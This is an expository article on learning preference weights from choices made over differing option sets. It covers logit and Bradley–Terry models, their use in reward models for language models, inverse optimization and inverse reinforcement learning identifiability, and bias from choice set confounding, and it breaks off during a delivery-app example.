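# Learning preference weights from choices made over varying sets of options

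## What a choice reveals when the available options differ

Preference weights are numbers that describe how much each feature of an option, such as its price, speed or safety, adds to the option's value for the person choosing. Researchers can rarely observe these weights directly, so they estimate them from recorded choices, such as which route a commuter took, which hotel a traveller booked, or which of two chatbot answers a reader preferred. Most of the methods come from discrete choice analysis, a branch of econometrics that studies choices among a finite number of options. Transport planners use these methods to forecast demand for a new train line, and AI developers use similar models to train chatbots to give answers people prefer.

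People choose only from the options available to them, which vary by person and by day. When a commuter who has no car rides the bus to work, her trip is evidence that she prefers the bus to walking, if walking was practical. It doesn't show how she would compare the bus with driving. An analyst who wrongly lists the car among her options will treat the trip as a choice of the bus over the car, and will conclude that she minds slow travel less, and expense more, than she does.

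The option set (also called the choice set, menu or feasible set) is the set of options a chooser could pick from on one occasion. The economist Daniel McFadden built much of the field around records of individual trips because these sets differ between people and occasions. As he recalled in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (2002), older planning models added up trips by city zone and so lost details like whether a car was available when someone had to travel. Individual records do not always show which options a person had, either. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) describes two widely used San Francisco travel surveys in which researchers filled in the option sets by rule. Driving counted as an option only for people with a licence and at least one car in the household, and walking only for people less than four miles from their destination.

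### Choosers, option sets and picks

One observation is a triple $(a, C, i)$: a chooser $a$, an option set $C$, and the option $i$ that the chooser picked. Tomlinson and colleagues break the process behind it into three steps. Someone enters the sample, that person faces an option set, and the person makes a pick. The probability of the whole triple is the product

$$\Pr(a)\;\Pr(C \mid a)\;\Pr(i \mid a, C).$$

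Only the last factor describes preferences, and most discrete choice research models that factor alone. The middle factor describes circumstances, which for the commuter include car ownership, distance to work and where the bus company runs its lines. An experimenter can assign option sets at random, but outside the laboratory the same facts about a person often affect both their options and their tastes. This is called choice set confounding, and it can bias the estimated weights. Many datasets also record option sets and choices but nothing about the choosers, and in others the analyst has to guess the option set.

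### From weights to probabilities

Write $y_i$ for the list of features of option $i$, and $\theta$ for the list of preference weights, one per feature. The value of the option is the weighted sum

$$v_i = \theta \cdot y_i = \sum_k \theta_k\, y_{ik}.$$

If people always took the option with the highest value, a single list of weights would predict every choice exactly. They do not, so the logit model makes the chance of picking an option proportional to the exponential of its value:

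$$\Pr(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{v_j}}.$$

Suppose a commuter's weights are −0.2 per dollar and −0.05 per minute, which means she would pay 25 cents to save a minute. Her choice probabilities for three ways of getting to work then depend on which of the three she has:

| Option | Cost | Time | Value | Chance, all three available | Chance, no car | Chance, too far to walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
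| Car | $6 | 20 min | −2.2 | 44% | – | 55% |
| Bus | $2 | 40 min | −2.4 | 36% | 65% | 45% |
| Walk | $0 | 60 min | −3.0 | 20% | 35% | – |

Her weights are the same in all three columns, but the chance that she takes the bus ranges from 36% to 65%. Bus ridership alone is therefore a poor guide to how much people like buses.

The exponential form follows exactly if each option's $v_i$ has an independent random value added to it and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The random values must come from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but slightly lopsided. Disciplines disagree about what the random value represents. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) explains that the psychological tradition treats individual choice as probabilistic by nature. McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic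 and the randomness as the analyst's ignorance of the person and the options. Either way, the size of the weights depends on the amount of noise. Doubling every weight makes choices more predictable without changing the trade-off between dollars and minutes, and as the weights grow without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one.

### The same pick, different evidence

The usual way to estimate $\theta$ is maximum likelihood. The analyst searches for the weights under which the observed picks were jointly most probable, or equivalently for the weights that maximise the sum of the log probabilities:

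$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_n \Big[\, \theta \cdot y_{i_n} - \log \sum_{j \in C_n} e^{\theta \cdot y_j} \Big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations. For the logit model, this function has no local maxima below its global maximum, so the maximum is easy to find. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, suspect that most practitioners adopt the model for this kind of convenience, without much thought about its assumptions.

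The pick appears in the first term inside the bracket. The rest of the option set appears only in the second, which is the logarithm of the denominator in the logit formula. To see what that denominator does, take the slope of one observation's contribution with respect to the weights:

$$y_i - \sum_{j \in C} \Pr(j \mid C)\, y_j.$$

Each observation moves the weights in the direction of the chosen option's feature list minus the average feature list that the model predicted for that option set.

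Suppose the commuter in the table takes the bus on three different days. When the bus is her only option, the expected features are the bus's features, so the difference is zero and the observation does not affect the estimate. When she could also walk, the bus costs $0.71 more and takes 7 minutes less than the model's expected values, so the estimate shifts toward a stronger dislike of slow travel and a weaker dislike of expense. When she could drive instead, the bus costs $2.20 less and takes 11 minutes more than the expected values, so both weights shift in the opposite direction. An analyst who knows only that she took the bus cannot tell how to adjust the weights.

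The same holds for machines that learn from people. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of human feedback to a robot fit one formula, the logit model with an extra coefficient for how rational the person is. In their example, a robot must cross a room with a rug in it. If a person sees two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot can infer that the rug is bad but nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates the same sort of path unprompted, the implied option set is every path the person could have shown, including those that never reach the goal. The demonstration is then also evidence that reaching the goal is good. In the formula, the numerator for a chosen path is the same in both cases, and only the denominator differs. But Jeon and colleagues point out that nobody observes an implicit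 option set, and a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference.

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. Maximum likelihood has this property when the model is correct and some technical conditions hold. Economists also call choices "consistent" when they agree with a theory or with one another, and McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, used both senses in consecutive sentences. If a person's tastes shift with the available options, their choices will disagree with one another, but a consistent estimator of a suitable model will still converge to those shifting tastes. "Consistent" has only the statistical meaning here. Weights are *stable across option sets* if an analyst gets the same weights, up to sampling error, whichever option sets are used to estimate them.

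### Origins, and the case of two options

The logit formula came to economics from psychology, where R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities. McFadden's 1974 paper on what he called conditional logit tied the formula to utility-maximising individuals and to observable features of the options, and gave analysts a practical way to estimate the weights. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, analysts using McFadden's scheme drew a person at random and recorded the person's attributes, the set of available alternatives and the actual choice.

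McFadden also tested the method on an option that did not exist yet. His team surveyed commuters while BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, was being built, so they had to apply weights estimated from option sets without BART to sets that included it. They forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admitted, however, that the team had been partly right for the wrong reasons. They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and they had predicted a bus share of 14.9% when the actual share was 12.2%.

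When the option set has only two members, the logit formula simplifies to

$$\Pr(i \mid \{i,j\}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_i - v_j)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Only the difference between the two values matters, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) drew that comparison with chess when it applied the model to AI. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and said which clip was better. A reward function, which assigns a number to each piece of behaviour, was then fitted so that differences in reward predicted their answers.

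Developers of language models now do much the same with pairs of written answers to one prompt. A neural network usually computes the value instead of a weighted sum of named features, but the statistics are the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the standard training loss as maximum likelihood for a binary logit, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry objective as the most common one for reward models. Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward, because adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change the differences between them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward becomes unique once the analyst knows its value for one reference option.

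Pairwise data also has the problem of differing option sets, because the pairs have different members even though they are all the same size. A reader who prefers a careful answer to a rude one chose from a different set than a reader who prefers the same careful answer to a witty one.

### When other options change the odds

In the table of commutes, the odds of bus against walking are about 1.8 to 1 whether or not the car is available. Every logit model has this property, because the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another:

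$$\frac{\Pr(i \mid C)}{\Pr(j \mid C)} = e^{v_i - v_j}.$$

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adding or removing other options does not change the odds between two options. Luce's axiom requires that the chance of picking an option from a large set equal the chance that the pick falls within a smaller set containing that option, times the chance of picking the option from the smaller set. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) explains that the two conditions are equivalent and presents Luce's theorem that only models of the logit form satisfy them if both options in every pair have some chance of being picked.

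IIA lets an analyst combine choices from different option sets. If it holds, the probabilities for any smaller set follow from those for the full set, and a weight learned from one set applies to another. But IIA can also give absurd predictions, an objection the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, works through the standard example, in which commuters choose between a car and a blue bus, and the company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one. If half of the commuters drove before, IIA requires each of the three options to end up with a third of them, so the share who drive falls from half to a third even though the new bus differs from the old one only in color.

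Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires that adding an option never raises the chance that an existing option is picked, so $\Pr(i \mid C) \ge \Pr(i \mid C \cup \{j\})$. Under regularity, a new tram line may take passengers from the bus, but it cannot increase the bus's share. Logit models satisfy this condition because a new option increases the denominator of each existing option's choice probability without changing the numerator.

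One remedy for the bus problem is a mixed logit, which describes a population in which each chooser follows a logit model with their own weights. Suppose half the commuters favour the car over any bus at odds of 99 to 1, and the other half favour any bus over the car at the same odds. With one bus on offer, 50% drive. With two identical buses, 49% still drive and about 25% take each bus. The population's odds of choosing the car over the blue bus have nearly doubled, even though every commuter obeys IIA. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits McFadden and Kenneth Train with showing that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes.

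Reward learning has the same difficulty. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) considers a logit model that assigns equal rewards to the answers "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" with the same reward lowers the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third. In a model with equal numbers of dog lovers and cat lovers, the share for "dog" stays at a half.

A context effect is a real change in how a chooser values an option, caused by the other options present. A diner who orders the medium-priced wine because the list also has a cheaper and a more expensive bottle is showing the compromise effect. In the decoy, or asymmetric dominance, effect, a plainly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. These effects violate IIA within a single person's choices, whereas a mixed logit violates it only in the combined choices of many people. A dataset that does not identify its choosers contains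 only the combined choices.

Regularity helps tell the two apart. In a mixed logit, adding an option can only lower each person's chance of picking any existing one, so the share of the population choosing an existing option cannot rise. If the same mix of people faced both option sets, an increase too large to be sampling error therefore rules out a simple mixture of logit choosers.

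## How variation in the option sets pins down the weights

Differences between option sets make weights harder to estimate, but they also provide much of the information about them. Suppose a chooser values each option at $a \cdot \text{quality} - b \cdot \text{cost}$ and always takes the one with the highest value. She picks an option with (quality, cost) of (3, 2) when the only alternative is (1, 1). Then $3a - 2b \ge a - b$, which simplifies to $2a \ge b$. If she dislikes cost at all ($b > 0$), the ratio $a/b$ is at least 1/2. Her choice is consistent with any higher ratio, and also with ignoring cost altogether ($b = 0$).

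On another day she picks (3, 2) over (4, 4). This means $3a - 2b \ge 4a - 4b$, so $a/b$ is at most 2. Together, the two picks put $a/b$ between 1/2 and 2 and show that both weights are positive, which the first pick alone did not.

To narrow the range further, an analyst needs an option set where different ratios in the range lead to different choices. A choice between (3, 2) and (4, 3) would show whether the ratio is above or below 1. The analyst would learn nothing from a choice between (3, 2) and (1, 3), because (1, 3) is worse on both attributes and the chooser would reject it at any ratio in the range.

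### The cone of compatible weights

With any number of features, picking option $i$ from the set $C$ gives one inequality for each option she passed over:

$$\theta \cdot (y_i - y_j) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } j \in C.$$

Each inequality rules out half of the space of possible weights, with a boundary that passes through zero. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves every inequality true. In the example, the cone is the wedge between the directions $(a,b) = (1,2)$ and $(2,1)$.

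Seeing the same choice from the same option set again adds no new inequalities. In *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) studied a person who faces one fixed problem many times, such as a patient who records her meals every day. Inverse optimization infers a decision-maker's objective from decisions, usually when the options are all the points that satisfy some constraints. Ahmadi et al. proved that in linear problems with a bounded option set, the best option is a single corner of the set for almost any weights. Many different weights make the same corner best, and these weights form a cone with as many dimensions as there are weights. Observing that corner more times cannot shrink the cone.

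In their simulations, where the records were noisy copies of one best decision, more records improved the estimate of that decision but not of the weights. In problems with 10 variables, going from 10 records to 10,000 cut the median error in the estimated decision from 1.5 to 0.06. The median cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights stayed between 0.07 and 0.23, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. An added assumption can sometimes determine the weights when the data cannot. Ahmadi and colleagues give a two-variable example in which requiring the weights to be non-negative leaves only one direction in the cone.

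The remaining uncertainty matters more when the cone is wider. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) considers a learner who has seen error-free choices from varying option sets and must now choose for the person from a new one. The learner's regret is the difference in value between the person's own best choice and the learner's choice, measured by the person's true weights. The regret bound depends on the angle $\alpha$ between the axis and the edge of the narrowest round cone that contains all the compatible weights. If $\alpha$ is at most 90 degrees, the smallest worst-case regret any learner can guarantee is $\sin \alpha$, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The learner achieves this by treating the axis as the true weights.

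In the quality and cost example, the weights compatible with the first pick fill a half-plane, so $\alpha$ is 90 degrees and the worst-case regret is 1. Repeating that pick a thousand times would leave the worst-case regret at 1. The second pick reduces $\alpha$ to about 18 degrees and the worst-case regret to 0.32, and the best guess is then $a = b$.

That worst case allows the new option set to be as awkward as possible. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, assumed instead that old and new situations come at random from the same source. Take $d$ weights and $T$ observed picks, and choose one set of compatible weights by a fixed rule, such as the set that minimises a suitable convex function. With probability at least $1 - \beta$, the share of new situations in which the person's pick is not among the best options under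 the chosen weights is at most

$$\frac{2}{T}\big(d + \ln(1/\beta)\big),$$

provided $T$ is larger than $2(d + \ln(1/\beta))$. For 10 weights, 1,000 picks and 95% confidence, the limit is 2.6%. Fatemi and colleagues also constructed a case in which no estimator of the kind they studied improves on the rate $d/T$.

The phrase "among the best options" allows ties. If the estimated weight on some feature is zero, options that differ only in that feature tie, and the prediction counts as correct under the formula whichever one the person picks. Fatemi and colleagues avoid this by taking weights from the middle of the cone. The guarantee also covers only picks in familiar kinds of situations, so a weight that rarely affects those picks can be badly wrong and do no harm until someone uses it on a new kind of option set.

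### Logit choices: equations instead of inequalities

Real choosers make inconsistent choices. If the chooser in the example once took (1, 1) over (3, 2), the inequalities would force her ratio to be exactly 1/2. If she also once took (4, 4) over (3, 2), only zero weights would satisfy all the inequalities.

In a logit model, the frequency of contradictions like these measures how strongly she prefers one option to another. By the odds formula given earlier, the log odds of her choosing option $i$ over option $j$ equal the difference in their values, $\theta \cdot (y_i - y_j)$.

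Suppose she takes (3, 2) over (1, 1) on 73% of occasions, so the log odds are 1 and $2a - b = 1$. If she also takes (3, 2) over (4, 4) 73% of the time, then $2b - a = 1$, and the only solution is $a = b = 1$. Repeated observations now help by making the frequencies more precise, but repeating only one of these choices leaves a line of solutions. To determine $d$ weights, the analyst needs $d$ feature differences, none of which is a linear combination of the others. A single option set with all three options would supply both equations, as long as IIA holds.

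No amount of variation in the option sets reveals the absolute level of the values or the scale of the noise. Only differences in value affect choices, so an analyst cannot estimate a separate weight for rain if rain adds the same amount to the value of every option on a given day. The weights in the solution $a = b = 1$ are measured relative to the scale of the noise. If weights estimated from hurried choices are half as large as those from careful choices, people may have the same preferences in both cases but choose more noisily when hurried.

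If the analyst gives each option its own value instead of building values from features, the options have to be connected, meaning that a chain of options links any two of them, with each neighboring pair in the chain appearing together in some option set. For example, if some readers compared answers A and B, others compared C and D, and no option set included answers from both groups, the data determine $v_A - v_B$ and $v_C - v_D$ but not how A compares with C, because adding 100 to both $v_C$ and $v_D$ changes no choice probability. One option set containing B and C would connect the groups. Connecting $n$ options takes at least $n - 1$ pairs.

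With a limited number of observations, options in each group must also win at least once against options in the other. If no option in one group ever loses to an option in the other, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap between the groups goes to infinity.

Shared features can replace the missing comparisons. If A and B differ only in quality, and C and D differ only in cost, the two comparisons determine both weights, and the weights predict how A compares with C. This works only if the same weights apply to both pairs, an assumption these data cannot test. Language model developers routinely rely on this assumption when readers compare only answers to the same prompt. No comparison then connects one prompt to another, so the model has to apply what it learns about good answers from some prompts to others.

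### Agents that plan ahead

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same reasoning for agents that act over many steps, such as drivers or mice in a maze. A reward function gives a number to each state the agent can be in, or to each action in each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The environment determines where each action leads, so changing the environment changes the option set. For example, adding a wall to a maze removes some routes.

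*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an example with a grid of squares. An agent that always takes the shortest path to square x may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y along the way. Its behaviour in one maze is not enough to tell which. In another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that y has some value and roughly how much. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) cannot be told apart in any maze, because they differ only by a constant and a scale and so lead to the same behaviour.

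Amin and Singh then asked how many environments an experimenter needs if she can design them freely and the agent always acts optimally. Their method has two stages:

1. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by knockout. In each environment she divides the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. This halves the number of candidates each time.
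2. For every other state, she lets the agent either stay there or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The probability at which the agent switches gives the state's reward. She finds it by repeatedly halving the range, for all states at once.

For $d$ states and precision $\varepsilon$, the number of environments is of order $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 are enough.

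Amin and Singh acknowledged that such complete control is unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter who can only build walls. On a 10 by 10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and estimation rule misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average. For several mazes, they proposed choosing each new maze to guarantee the largest cut in the volume of compatible rewards. They proved that this method comes close to the best possible plan, using only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

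If the agent's choices are noisy, two environments can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents whose choice of action in each state follows a logit model. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes later, and the observed frequencies do not separate the two. For any function $v$ giving the future value of each state, the reward

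$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed behaviour. Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the frequency of action $a$ in state $s$, $\lambda$ is the noise scale, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ gives the probability of moving to each next state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The frequencies in each state add up to one, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent equations, and $n$ unknowns are left over.

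Suppose the learner also observes behaviour in another environment with the same rewards. Both environments must give the same $f(s,a)$, which yields $nk$ equations for $2n$ future values. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. A different discount factor can be enough even when the transitions are the same.

Two environments are far fewer than Amin and Singh's logarithmic number, largely because choice frequencies give equations, while error-free choices give inequalities. But Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows the noise scale and all the frequencies exactly. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the frequencies cause large errors in the reward.

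Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that anyone can check on a computer. Two environments identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1,$$

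where $T^1_{a}$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment 1 and $I$ is the identity matrix. The rank falls one short of the $2n$ columns because of the constant that nobody can recover. In 100 randomly generated tests with 18 states, the rank was 35 every time, as required. The condition extends to any number of experts.

Identification always fails if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and everything else. In a grid with wind, no number of experts can reveal whether the agent enjoys windy days, because it can't seek or avoid them. Rain on the commute raised the same problem.

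Observations of experts can be enough to predict optimal behaviour in a new environment even when they don't identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues proved that observing experts in two environments is enough to predict optimal behaviour in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. In their windy grid, observations of experts under four wind patterns were enough to train an agent that acted optimally under new patterns, although the reward was still unidentified.

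Knowing which features the reward depends on also helps identify it. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the matrix had rank 552, but identification required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the data determined all three weights exactly.

These results all assume that the reward is the same in every environment. If it differs between two experts, the equations may have no solution, which would show that the assumption is false. But when the frequencies are estimated from limited data, the equations never hold exactly, so someone has to judge whether the mismatch is too large to be chance.

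### Choosers who fall short, and choosers who differ

Most inverse optimization methods look for weights that make the observed choices optimal. When people regularly do worse than they could, these methods produce compromise weights that partly fit the mistakes. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) instead looks for weights whose best option is at least as good as the observed choice on every component. In one test, Kitaoka took a simulated agent's optimal solution to a knapsack problem and reduced each item count by one with probability 0.2. With 20 kinds of item and the same optimization algorithm, the new objective met its goal on the observed problems in 98% of runs, compared with 16% for the standard objective. With 100 kinds of item, the rates were 76% and 0%. Across five experiments and three algorithms, the new objective did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

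Weights found this way are useful for making better decisions, but they are weaker evidence about preferences. Kitaoka proved that, for one class of option sets, equal weights on every component always minimise the new objective. Success on those problems therefore provides little evidence of what the agent cared about.

People also differ from one another, and the same person may want different things in different situations. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) estimates a whole distribution of preferences that changes with the context. Its example is a ridesharing company whose drivers often ignore the recommended route. The method uses features of each road segment and the share of drivers who took it to learn how much drivers' perceived cost of the segment varies. The company can then allow for this variation when it assigns drivers to riders.

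Hudson and colleagues measured the squared gap between the expected cost of an assignment under the predicted preferences and under the true ones. This squared gap was 2.4 to 114 times smaller with their method than with one that was given the true average preferences but ignored risk. These results come from synthetic road networks where the true distribution of preferences was known. Real drivers' preferences may not fit the family of distributions that an analyst picks.

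### Why pairs cannot show which preferences go together

When preferences differ across a population, an analyst may want to know which ones go together, such as whether people who like tuna also like fatty tuna. The usual pairwise comparisons cannot show this if the analyst has only the overall frequencies. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this limit for the probit model, in which the options' values follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$.

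Suppose tuna, fatty tuna and sea urchin are equally popular on average. If people's tastes for them are independent and equally variable, each dish wins half of its pairwise comparisons and a third of the choices from all three. If everyone instead values tuna and fatty tuna almost identically, and their taste for sea urchin is independent of their taste for tuna, each dish still wins half of its pairwise comparisons. But sea urchin now gets about half of the choices from all three, and tuna and fatty tuna get about a quarter each, as with the identical red and blue buses.

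When the averages differ, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A modest majority could mean a small average difference that nearly everyone shares, or a large average difference with a lot of disagreement. For three options, pairs supply three numbers, but there are four unknowns even after the analyst fixes the constant and the scale. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances fit any set of pairwise probabilities.

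Choices from three options supply what is missing. People who would pick $j$ over $k$, but do not pick $j$ once $i$ is also available, must rank $i$ first, $j$ second and $k$ third. So

$$\Pr(i \succ j \succ k) = \Pr(j \mid \{j,k\}) - \Pr(j \mid \{i,j,k\}).$$

The formula uses choices from both pairs and triples of the same options. The choices from all three dishes would not be enough alone, because the three shares add up to one, so only two are independent. The six ranking probabilities do determine the means and covariances for three options. With more options, a pair shared by two triples puts them on the same scale, much as shared options connect separate groups of comparisons.

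The subtraction is valid only if adding $i$ does not change how people value $j$ and $k$. If it does, the formula's result will show this context effect as a pattern in people's tastes.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also gave an estimator and showed that the sample size it needs grows with the square of the number of options, which is close to the best possible. However, their bound on the sample size also grows with the 24th power of $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how common every ranking of three options is. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies the bound by more than 16 million, so the guarantee is of little practical use when some rankings are rare.

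In the paper's experiments, models predicted a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. On synthetic data with equal averages and strong correlations, the probit model trained on triples was right 79% of the time, while the logit model and the probit model trained on pairs did no better than guessing. The differences were much smaller on real data. On film and joke ratings, the triples model was about as accurate as the logit model, at 57% to 62%, and the pairs model was slightly worse. In a survey where every participant ranked the same types of sushi, the triples model predicted 68% of choices correctly, against 66% for the logit model and 65% for the pairs model. The paper attributes the modest gain over logit to large differences in average popularity, which already predict most choices.

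Correlations matter more when deciding which options to offer. For a sushi menu with two items, the logit model selected tuna and fatty tuna, the two most popular. The probit model trained on triples replaced one of them with sea urchin, which some people love and others avoid, and more people then found a favourite on the menu.

Larger option sets are one way to learn such patterns, and recording who made each choice is another, because several pairwise answers from the same person also show which preferences go together. In the synthetic test, a method that used each person's individual ratings reached 78%, almost the same as a method trained on triples.

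## How bias arises when the options offered depend on the chooser

The sushi calculation compared choices from pairs with choices from triples, on the assumption that the same mix of people made both. Most comparisons across option sets need this assumption. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, describes it as a hidden randomised trial, because analysts read the data as if people had received their option sets at random. But a food delivery app shows people restaurants like the ones they ordered from before, and an insurance broker presents plans that a household will probably like. People who face different option sets may then have different tastes, and an analyst who compares their choices can mistake that difference for an effect of the options.

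### When choice shares match the population

Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of the whole population would pick option $i$ if everyone faced the set $C$. This is the average of $\Pr(i \mid a, C)$ over all choosers, written $\mathrm{E}_a[\Pr(i \mid a, C)]$. The data give $\Pr(i \mid C)$, the share among people who actually faced $C$. In their Observation 1, Tomlinson and colleagues state that the two are equal if at least one of these conditions holds:

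1. Option sets are independent of choosers, so $\Pr(C \mid a) = \Pr(C)$ for everyone.
2. Preferences are the same for all choosers, so $\Pr(i \mid a, C) = \Pr(i \mid C)$ for everyone.

The proof takes two lines. The observed share is an average over the people who faced $C$, and Bayes' rule gives the make-up of that group:

$$\Pr(i \mid C) = \sum_a \Pr(a \mid C)\,\Pr(i \mid a, C) = \sum_a \Pr(a)\,\frac{\Pr(C \mid a)}{\Pr(C)}\,\Pr(i \mid a, C).$$

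Under the first condition, the fraction equals 1, which leaves the population average. Under the second, $\Pr(i \mid a, C)$ is the same for everyone, so any weighted average of it equals that same value.

The fraction also shows where the bias comes from. Someone who is twice as likely as the average person to face $C$ counts twice as much in the observed share. This distorts the share if the people who count extra like option $i$ more, or less, than others. Even when both conditions fail, the two shares can agree. For example, a pet shop might offer different animals in different towns, and tastes might vary within each town. If the mix of tastes is the same in every town, the observed shares are still right.

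### Cats, dogs and fish

Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate the problem with people choosing a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who pick a cat over a dog three times out of four. The rest are dog people, who pick a dog three times out of four. Nobody ever picks a fish, and offering one changes nobody's chances of picking a cat or a dog. However, dog people see a fish among their options three times out of four, and cat people only one time in four. With 1,600 people, the expected numbers are:

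| | Offered cat, dog | Picked dog | Offered cat, dog, fish | Picked dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cat people | 300 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| 1,200 dog people | 300 | 225 | 900 | 675 |
| Everyone | 600 | 300 (50%) | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

If all 1,600 people had been offered the same set, 100 cat people and 900 dog people would have picked a dog. That is 62.5% of the total, whether or not the set included the fish.

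An analyst who sees only option sets and picks will find that dogs win half the time without a fish and 70% of the time with one. This difference arises because the group offered a fish is 90% dog people, while the other group is half cat people, but the analyst could conclude that the fish makes dogs more appealing, as a decoy would. More data would not help, because it would only make the estimates of 50% and 70% more precise. If the shop had shown the fish mostly to cat people instead, with the probabilities swapped, dogs would win 70% of the time without the fish and 50% with it, and the fish would seem to make dogs less appealing.

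The rise from 50% to 70% violates regularity, and no mixed logit can produce it when the same mix of people faces both sets. The ranking formula from the sushi example also fails, because it puts the share of people who rank fish first, dogs second and cats third at 50% minus 70%, or −20%. If the analyst knows who is a cat person, inverse probability weighting brings both the 50% and the 70% back to 62.5%.

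### Rational choosers can produce any pattern

Tomlinson and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that a mixed logit can produce any system of choice probabilities when the option sets depend on the chooser.

A simple construction shows why. Write down any shares you like for each option set. For each set $C$, invent one kind of chooser who always faces $C$, and give that chooser the values $v_i = \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share you wrote down for option $i$. The shares in a set add up to one, so the logit formula returns them exactly:

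$$\frac{e^{\log p_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{\log p_j}} = p_i.$$

Each invented chooser has fixed values and obeys IIA, and together they reproduce the whole table, whatever shares it contains. A share of exactly zero would require a value of minus infinity, but a low enough value brings the share as close to zero as needed.

For the pet data, the construction gives 600 people who are indifferent between cats and dogs and never see a fish, and 1,000 people who favour dogs by 7 to 3 and always see one. These two groups fit the data exactly as well as the original cat people and dog people. So does a population of identical people who like dogs more when there is a fish in the shop. We cannot tell which of the three explanations is true from the option sets and picks alone.

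Wang proves a similar result without the logit model. For each option in each option set, the proof constructs a group of people who rank that option first and always face that set. If each group is as large as the number of people who chose that option from that set, the groups reproduce the data without anyone making a mistake. So if option sets may depend on preferences in any way, no choice data can refute the claim that everyone chooses rationally. Both constructions give each option set its own separate population, which is far more extreme than any real recommender. But in the pet example, moderate sorting was enough to produce a gap of 20 percentage points.

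The data still limit what the population's tastes can be. In Wang's main example, half of a delivery app's users prefer Aki, a sushi restaurant, to a pizzeria, and the other half prefer the pizzeria. The app then adds Chiyo, an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Aki gets 10% of the orders from users who don't see Chiyo and 90% of the orders from those who do.

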